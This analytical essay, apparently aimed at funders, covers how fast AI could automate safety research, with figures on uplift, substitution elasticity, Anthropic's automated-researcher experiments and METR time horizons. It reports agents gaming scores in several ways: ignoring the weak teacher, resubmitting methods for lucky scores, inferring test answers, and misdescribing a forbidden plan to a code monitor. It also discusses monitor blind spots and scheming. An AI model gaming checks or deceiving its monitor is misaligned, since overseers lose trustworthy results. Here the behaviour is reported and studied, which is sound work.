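These conclusions assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. In a variant where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write wordier code. In an early-2025 METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the variant then gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. The correction also weakens the lower bound on σ. With a 4.4-fold rise, a σ of 0.3 requires coding to be about 20 times faster and to take up 11 percent of researchers' time, which is not much harder to believe than what Kwa accepted for a σ of 0.5.

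People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. The model already covers some of this, since code that takes little effort is worth writing even if it adds little. It leaves out people who write code because they enjoy working with AI. They may not notice the wasted time, since developers in the same trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

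Kwa still thinks uplift is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but says others at METR disagree. Kwa quotes one of them, Nate Rush, who argues that no single measure can show how much AI is speeding up research at this stage. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Ryan Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is close to this at 1.55.

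### From researcher uplift to faster research

Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast don't make research 2.83 times as fast if they have no more compute for experiments. Redwood Research suggests the formula

speed of research = U^0.55 · C^0.45

where U is researcher uplift and C is the growth in experiment compute. With compute fixed, C is 1 and the speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this to explain how uplift could exceed 2 while Anthropic reported that AI had brought its overall progress "well short of" a doubling.

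The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.1. The formula is also Cobb-Douglas, so it assumes σ = 1 between labor and experiment compute. The results below keep the same initial weights but use other values of σ.

| σ between labor and experiment compute | Speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Speed-up from an uplift of 100 |
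|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 41 |

At present levels of uplift, the value of σ hardly affects how fast research goes, so measuring today's speedup gives little evidence about σ. The value becomes important only when AI labor is abundant, which is when a funder who saves expects to spend. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

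### Which inputs each estimate compares

These estimates concern several different pairs of inputs.

| Source | Inputs compared | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, baseline | Research labor and experiment compute | 2.58 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier version | Research labor and frontier experiments | about 0 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Labor and capital in US manufacturing | 0.7 |
| Forethought | Research labor and compute | 0.83 to 1, by judgment |
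| Redwood Research | Research labor and experiment compute | 1, assumed |
| Kwa | Coding and a researcher's other work | probably above 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | Different research tasks, some done by AI | 0.61, assumed |

Only the last two rows are relevant to whether AI can replace human researchers, and neither measures this directly. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an existing economic model of automation and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Kwa's bound applies to people and AI only to the extent that AI does the coding and people do the rest.

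### Whether safety research differs

All the AI figures in the table concern research that makes models more capable. Much safety research uses less compute for experiments, and this difference can matter more than σ. Cunningham and colleagues, like Jones, equate an input's exponent with its share of spending. If a safety team spends 80 percent of its budget on labor, a reasonable labor exponent is therefore 0.8 instead of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up the team's research by a factor of 2.3.

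With σ = 0.7, unlimited labor can speed up research at most fivefold if experiments initially take up half of the budget, but about 43-fold if they take up a fifth. A safety team can therefore gain a lot from cheap AI labor before compute limits it, even if labor and compute are complements.

Safety projects also differ in the kind of compute they need. Testing whether a monitor catches sabotage by a frontier model requires running that model but not training it, so the test gets cheaper as running models gets cheaper. The rising cost of experiments in the frontier version applies mainly to projects that have to train very large models, such as testing whether a method that makes small models honest also works on large ones. A foundation could rarely pay for such a project, so its σ may be closer to the baseline estimate than an AI company's.

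Human judgment may limit research more than compute does. In Kwa's model with σ = 1, a safety researcher who spent 30 percent of their time coding gets an uplift of only 1.9, and someone who mostly writes definitions or proofs gets less. Kwa quotes Anthropic's own assessment that acceleration is concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". For safety work that depends on judgment, σ between people and AI labor matters more, and nobody has estimated it.

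The most direct way to measure σ would be an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute, using AI labor instead of human labor to save money. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also concludes that targeted experiments are the best next step because existing data are so weak. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

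Doubling one input is too small a change for this purpose. With equal weights, it raises output by 33 percent when σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent when σ = 2, a difference that few managers could judge. Asking about a tenfold increase would be more useful, because it raises output 1.8-fold when σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold when σ = 2.

Whitfill and Wu's method would also avoid the problem that safety research has no agreed measure of progress. A funder could give several dozen safety teams grants to divide freely among salaries, AI labor and experiments. It could then offer randomly chosen teams a discount on one of the three and record how each team changes its spending. Randomizing the discounts would avoid much of the uncertainty about why companies buy compute, which affects estimates based on company data. Separate discounts on AI labor and on experiments would show how well each replaces people.

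## What automated safety researchers have done in experiments

Two Anthropic experiments give some indication of how well AI can replace people in safety research. In each, AI agents and human researchers worked on the same safety problems. The agents scored higher both times, at a much lower hourly cost. In both experiments a computer could score every attempt, which is impossible for much of safety research.

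### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the first experiment, on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this with today's models, researchers use a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the more capable AI. The small model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. The task is to train the larger model on these labels so that it becomes much better than the small one. In the main test, the models judged which of two chat answers was better.

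The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here teacher is the small model's accuracy, student is the larger model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If teacher were 60 percent and ceiling were 80 percent, student would be 64.6 percent at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4 percent at a PGR of 0.97.

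Two people spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, a vague starting direction such as using interpretability tools, and access to a server that returned the PGR of anything it submitted. The agents chose their own methods, wrote the code, ran the training and posted their findings to a shared forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best PGR was 0.97.

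Some of their methods were simple. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one that trains the larger model first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then more gently on all of them. This method alone scored 0.68.

The agents' work cost about $18,000 for model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. The two people's labor cost $16,800 if they worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate that a later Anthropic study paid its human researchers. On those assumptions, the two efforts cost roughly the same, but the agents worked for 800 hours and the people for about 112. People might also have reached well above 0.23 if they'd had 800 hours and the freedom to invent new methods.

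### Where the methods stopped working

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied on the larger model's guesses from before training, which were much poorer for code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, produced a gain of half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect they used the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinion. They also found that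 the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Others kept retraining with different random settings until a run happened to score well, or worked out test answers from changes in the score. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of them, and the agents found new tricks after each fix.

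Without starting directions, the nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human result, compared with more than four times with directions. The exponent λ describes this crowding, and a few words of human instruction removed much of it. But more detailed instructions hurt performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could try a small experiment first and change course.

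### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten ways a model can misbehave, such as sycophancy, where it gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model without damaging that model's general abilities.

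Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each research agent then picked a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. All five research agents could see one another's results and build on them.

Each failure had three to five tests. A method's score on a test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 20 percent on a third scores 50 percent overall, compared with an ordinary average of 60 percent. If it closes none of the gap on the third, its overall score is zero.

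The table below gives the results from the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The last column shows how long the five agents took to outperform the best human idea.

| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal) | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
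| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

These methods transferred better than those from April. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all the gains also appeared in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior. Using several tests seems to have been essential, since methods agents developed against a single test did not generalize.

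The study also includes a trial close to production scale, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit used in the comparison, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

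The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. Both changes seem justified, because other researchers had already built tests for the ten failures.

### How fair was the human comparison?

The human ideas came from 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and averaged 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea.

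An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips for training, so it isn't comparable with the $22 figure from April, which includes it.

The biggest difference was that people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They submitted written ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented. The agents saw about 150 scores per failure and could correct their mistakes after each one. The scoring rule increased the human disadvantage, because one test without improvement reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of the ideas for these failures might have needed only a small adjustment, which a researcher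 would have made after seeing the first result.

Picking the best of 150 attempts also makes the agents look better than they are. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best would still score about 8 points above the average. This effect is too small to explain the largest leads, but it could matter for the small ones.

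Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. A fairer contest would let people see their scores and revise their methods over several days. People might still cost more than agents, since 150 attempts at even one hour each would cost $22,500 in wages.

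Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. In the April experiment, by contrast, starting directions helped a great deal. A likely reason for the difference is that the August agents all began by reading a literature survey. When the researchers removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent.

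The agents therefore still depended on ideas that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper. Earlier findings made cheap AI labor more productive here, as they do in the models with a positive φ. A field with less published work would give agents less to start from.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, they made training data that imitated the tests or misdescribed a forbidden plan to the monitor. Only one cheating attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. But the monitor that searched for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

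### Research that has no score

Both experiments gave agents feedback that was quick, easy to get and fairly trustworthy. In a report cited in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), METR found agents exceptionally strong on this kind of problem, where progress is easy to verify and an agent can try many approaches. It also found their judgment significantly worse than that of human experts.

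In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such feedback. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for experiments per question. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

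The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that outscored 28 researchers in Anthropic's August study. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Reviewers gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the conclusions much broader than the evidence supported. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

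More labor would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. So far, this test is the closest thing to an experiment on the part of safety research that Anthropic's studies leave out.

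Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who proposed the growing grants for automated safety work, has a similar impression from using the models. He finds them much worse at conceptual reasoning than their coding ability would lead him to expect. They rarely produce ideas he considers good in areas he knows well, such as monitoring and tests for scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own aims). They seem to him to look for any answer rather than a good one. He expects rapid gains if developers train models on such tasks, but that training requires someone who can grade the answers.

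In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models choose among research proposals, which is one conceptual skill. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written proposals and kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with these ratings 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but it is fairly clear that the models did worse overall than human researchers.

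People are not very reliable judges of proposals either. The researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals and removed the less confident ratings. A funder who has people choose projects makes better decisions than one who relies on today's models, but still makes many mistakes.

Cooper and colleagues give more reason to expect progress. Their index combines three benchmarks of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. The largest compares how models and human specialists rate arguments about topics such as decision theory and AI risk. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the largest benchmark to approach its ceiling around August 2027.

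Rating an existing argument is easier than finding a new one, so a model could reach that ceiling and still be a poor conceptual researcher. But a model that rates arguments well would be useful for filtering AI-written research and for training better models.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about research that looks convincing but is wrong than about research that people recognize as poor, which does little damage. They call a task fuzzy when it has no clear standard of success, and hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Agents could get this wrong without intending to sabotage the work.

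Training makes such errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for research that human reviewers approve, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. AI mistakes may also look different from human ones. For example, an agent might give a file a name that shows the model it is being tested. And agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and after reading them there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is about 5 percent,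 some fifty times higher. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is weaker for research that doesn't feed directly into a release decision. For instance, a faulty monitor that a company tests on weak models can fail harmlessly and lead to a better one. They also don't measure how often such errors lead to a dangerous release. Still, more AI labor helps least with the kind of research they describe, because having more papers makes the final judgment harder.

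### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose 80 percent of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 30 times faster, while the other 20 percent takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 80/30 + 20 = 22.7 days, so the whole becomes about 4.4 times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (p/g + (1 − p)/j)

where p is the share of time spent on the automated work, g is the speed-up of that work and j is the speed-up of everything else.

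| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work 30× faster, the rest unchanged | That work 30× faster, the rest 2× faster | That work instant, the rest unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 7.9 | 5 |
| 95% | 12 | 18 | 20 |

In the middle row, making the automated work instant raises the total only from 4.4 to 5, while doubling the speed of the remaining work raises it to 7.9. David Africa, who also reviewed one of the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test, estimates in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that AI might roughly double the speed of turning vague worries into precise questions. He considers this step, rather than carrying out experiments, the main bottleneck in alignment research, and he expected no large jump beyond that doubling within 18 months of March 2026.

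The same limit applies to cost. Suppose an hour of an agent's work costs $4 and needs ten minutes of checking by a person who earns $150 an hour. The total is $29, of which $25 pays for the person. If AI labor becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls only to about $25. Waiting for cheaper models would therefore save a funder less than $4 per hour of agent work, while finding a way to halve the checking time would save $12.50 immediately.

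This arithmetic assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work (σ = 0). Researchers can often change the mix, for example by running many more experiments and thinking less about each. Kwa's formula for researcher uplift allows for this. If 80 percent of the work becomes 30 times faster, the total speed-up is about 8 when σ between the two kinds of work is 0.5, 15 when σ = 1 and 24 when σ = 2. The 4.4 is therefore a lower limit for given values of p and g, and how far a team can exceed it depends on how well extra experiments can make up for limited judgment.

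### What people still have to do

Anthropic suggests that, on problems with a good score, the number of attempts may compensate for agents' poor sense of which ideas are promising. The August study offers more direct evidence, because adding a human idea to a run full of AI ideas did not noticeably raise the result. It should have if human and AI ideas were strong complements. People and AI therefore look like close substitutes for proposing and testing methods against a fixed score, so σ is high. With AI at $4 an hour and people at $150, a funder has little reason to pay people for this work.

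Three other inputs still came mainly from people. People chose the problems, and performance on TASTE suggests that today's models are worse at choosing them than experienced researchers. People also built the tests. Wen and colleagues worked hard to remove patterns that agents could exploit, but the agents found others. People then checked the results. This was fairly quick in April, when the researchers spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Checking may take much longer when no score shows which of a thousand results deserve attention.

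Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups the design of tests with conceptual research for this reason, although the people who design tests usually run experiments too. He expects better measures to become more valuable as AI automates experiments, but warns that a poor measure can be worse than none. If people are better at judging how to train a safe model than at measuring its safety, optimizing the measure could produce a less safe model than following their best judgment.

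For these inputs, σ between people and AI labor is probably well below 1 at present. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had money and time to spare but could not produce a good paper, as one would expect when judgment is the scarce input. The test is a weak basis for estimating σ, but it is a reason not to apply the high σ from Anthropic's experiments to safety research as a whole.

The σ for the whole field depends on how much of its work has a usable score. Paying for a good test of, say, sabotage by AI agents moves part of the field from the low-σ group to the high-σ group. Africa thinks that new ways of checking claims about alignment could cause such a shift suddenly.

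## How long useful automated safety research may last

Saved money helps only if a funder can spend it before the automation window closes. The waiting rule accounts for the chance of missing the window, but a funder who doesn't miss it may still be unable to spend most of the money in time. Suppose a fund holds $105 million when the window opens, and safety teams can usefully spend at most $5 million a month. If the window lasts a year, the teams spend $60 million and $45 million is left when it closes. If it lasts six months, they spend only $30 million.

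The window opens at different times for different kinds of research. It has arguably already opened for finding training methods against the ten failures in Anthropic's August experiment. It can also open earlier for an AI company, which can use a new model before anyone else can rent it.

Automated safety research would stop being useful after a catastrophe, or once there was a model that its developers couldn't control or correct. It could also stop being useful without any visible event, for example if a company has already chosen the training method for its most capable system and has no time to replace that method.

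The faster AI improves, the shorter the period in which automated safety research is useful. Suppose that, at the pace of 2024 and 2025, it would take two years to get from AI that can do most safety research to dangerous systems. At twice that pace, it would take one year, and at five times that pace, less than five months.

### The pace in late 2026

METR tracks the pace of AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. To find it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

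The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. If the 3.6-month trend continues, the longest horizon will grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

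METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast time horizons are growing than of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

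Work inside companies is also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own research. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also did worse on the new METR tests that call for judgment. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A funder can therefore expect fast progress on safety research that a computer can check, but these data don't reliably predict progress on the rest.

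METR also studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

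Outsiders can check only part of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The assessment found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

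METR could not establish exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. The main estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

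If overall progress has doubled in speed, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if only research on algorithms has sped up, it must be going two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula, labor must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Further gains also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times. With Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine would become 3.5 to 7.4.

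These figures are well above Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. Uplift may have risen quickly since then, or one of the methods may be wrong. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but developers have misjudged their own speed before.

Forecasters disagree about what happens next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest among the group, had previously estimated a 50 percent chance that it would happen before 2029.

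Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling shows that extra labor can speed up research without extra compute, which rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become the limit later. Even without continued acceleration, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which gives a window of eight to twelve months in the example with a two-year gap.

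A funder should not wait for full automation to start spending. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking that AI can greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Warnings can also come late. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

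### Which research AI may take over first

The window could be short or nonexistent for some safety work if AI speeds up capability research first. Jan Wehner, an AI safety researcher, describes a scenario in which capability research becomes ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research doesn't until 2032. In those two years, capability research would progress as much as it would have in 20 years at the old pace.

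To forecast the order, Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI can speed up the area more easily. He skimmed papers from each area, then averaged his own ratings with those of three AI models, giving his own more weight. The table shows his weights and the average for each group of five areas.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
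|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for extra compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Wehner concludes that most capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does. He spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain. It gives the order of events but no dates.

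Most of the gap between the safety and capability scores comes from feedback. If safety research had feedback as clear as capability research has, and nothing else changed, its average score would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, almost the same as for capabilities. Compute narrows the gap, because a shortage of chips holds back capability research more, but Wehner would have to more than double the weight on compute to make the two averages equal.

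One reply is that AI already does the safety work that has clear feedback. In Anthropic's experiments, agents found better training methods than people did when a computer could score every attempt. The order of automation may therefore depend less on whether research concerns safety than on whether it has clear feedback. Wehner's own results partly support this. Research on controlling untrusted AI (5.78) and testing for dangerous capabilities (5.93) scored higher than improvements to pretraining algorithms (5.37), while alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

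Recent evidence casts some doubt on these rankings. Wehner rated pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as the hardest kind of capability research to speed up. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have recently improved unusually fast at predicting unseen text from the company's own codebase. Their prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. These figures alone don't show whether automated research or larger training runs caused the speedup.

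Wehner ranked testing for dangerous capabilities first among safety areas. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Running existing tests and inventing good ones are part of the same field, but AI may automate them years apart. A forecast for the whole field doesn't show that difference, so a funder would do better to ask which tasks within a project can be scored reliably.

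Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the investment developers need to make at each stage of AI development to stay safe. He expects this tax to be low at first, because systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. He expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent and to fall by the time AI is far beyond human ability, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of making AI safe.

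The order in which AI automates different kinds of research is another reason for the peak. Before the middle stage, research moves at roughly human speed, so no field can get far ahead of the others. At the last stage, AI can automate every field well. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others, and capability research has an advantage because its progress is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt notes that safety research could in principle get ahead instead, but that the period would still be dangerous even if both outcomes were equally likely.

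Cotton-Barratt also suspects that AI with a deep understanding of a subject would no longer need to rely on simple measures. A reader doubted that AI would become good at philosophy by default, since language models had improved most where answers are clearly right or wrong. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research mainly needs a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can test yet. Developers can select for this skill by training models on similar questions whose answers they know. If he is right, AI will eventually become useful for conceptual safety research, but possibly only during or after the most dangerous stage.

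The early stage and the peak require different spending from funders. Work that keeps the first risky systems safe has to be done before the better researchers of the middle stage are available. Cotton-Barratt also wants more political work now to prepare governments and companies to bear a high safety tax later, and more effort before the peak to give safety research an advantage from AI.

### How much research fits into the window

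Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate of how much AI could add to safety research before it outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. He considered a case in which that happens within four years. In what he called a quite optimistic scenario, AI first triples the rate of research labor for a year and then raises it tenfold for another year. Delays and other difficulties then remove half of the benefit. The formula is

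extra years = (1 − loss) × [2·T₃ + 9·T₁₀]

where T₃ and T₁₀ are the years spent at threefold and tenfold speed. The multipliers are 2 and 9 because one year of research would have happened anyway. With a year at each speed and a loss of one half, the result is 5.5, which Greenblatt rounds to six. The table varies both assumptions.

| Time at 3× and at 10× | 25% lost | 50% lost | 75% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
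| 1 year and 1 year | 8.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 year and 3 months | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 months and 6 months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 months and 3 months | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 year and none | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The tenfold stage produces most of the extra research and is also the most likely to be short. Greenblatt expected AI that multiplies research labor tenfold to arrive less than a year before AI that outperforms top experts. If it arrives three months before, the total falls from 5.5 years to 2.1.

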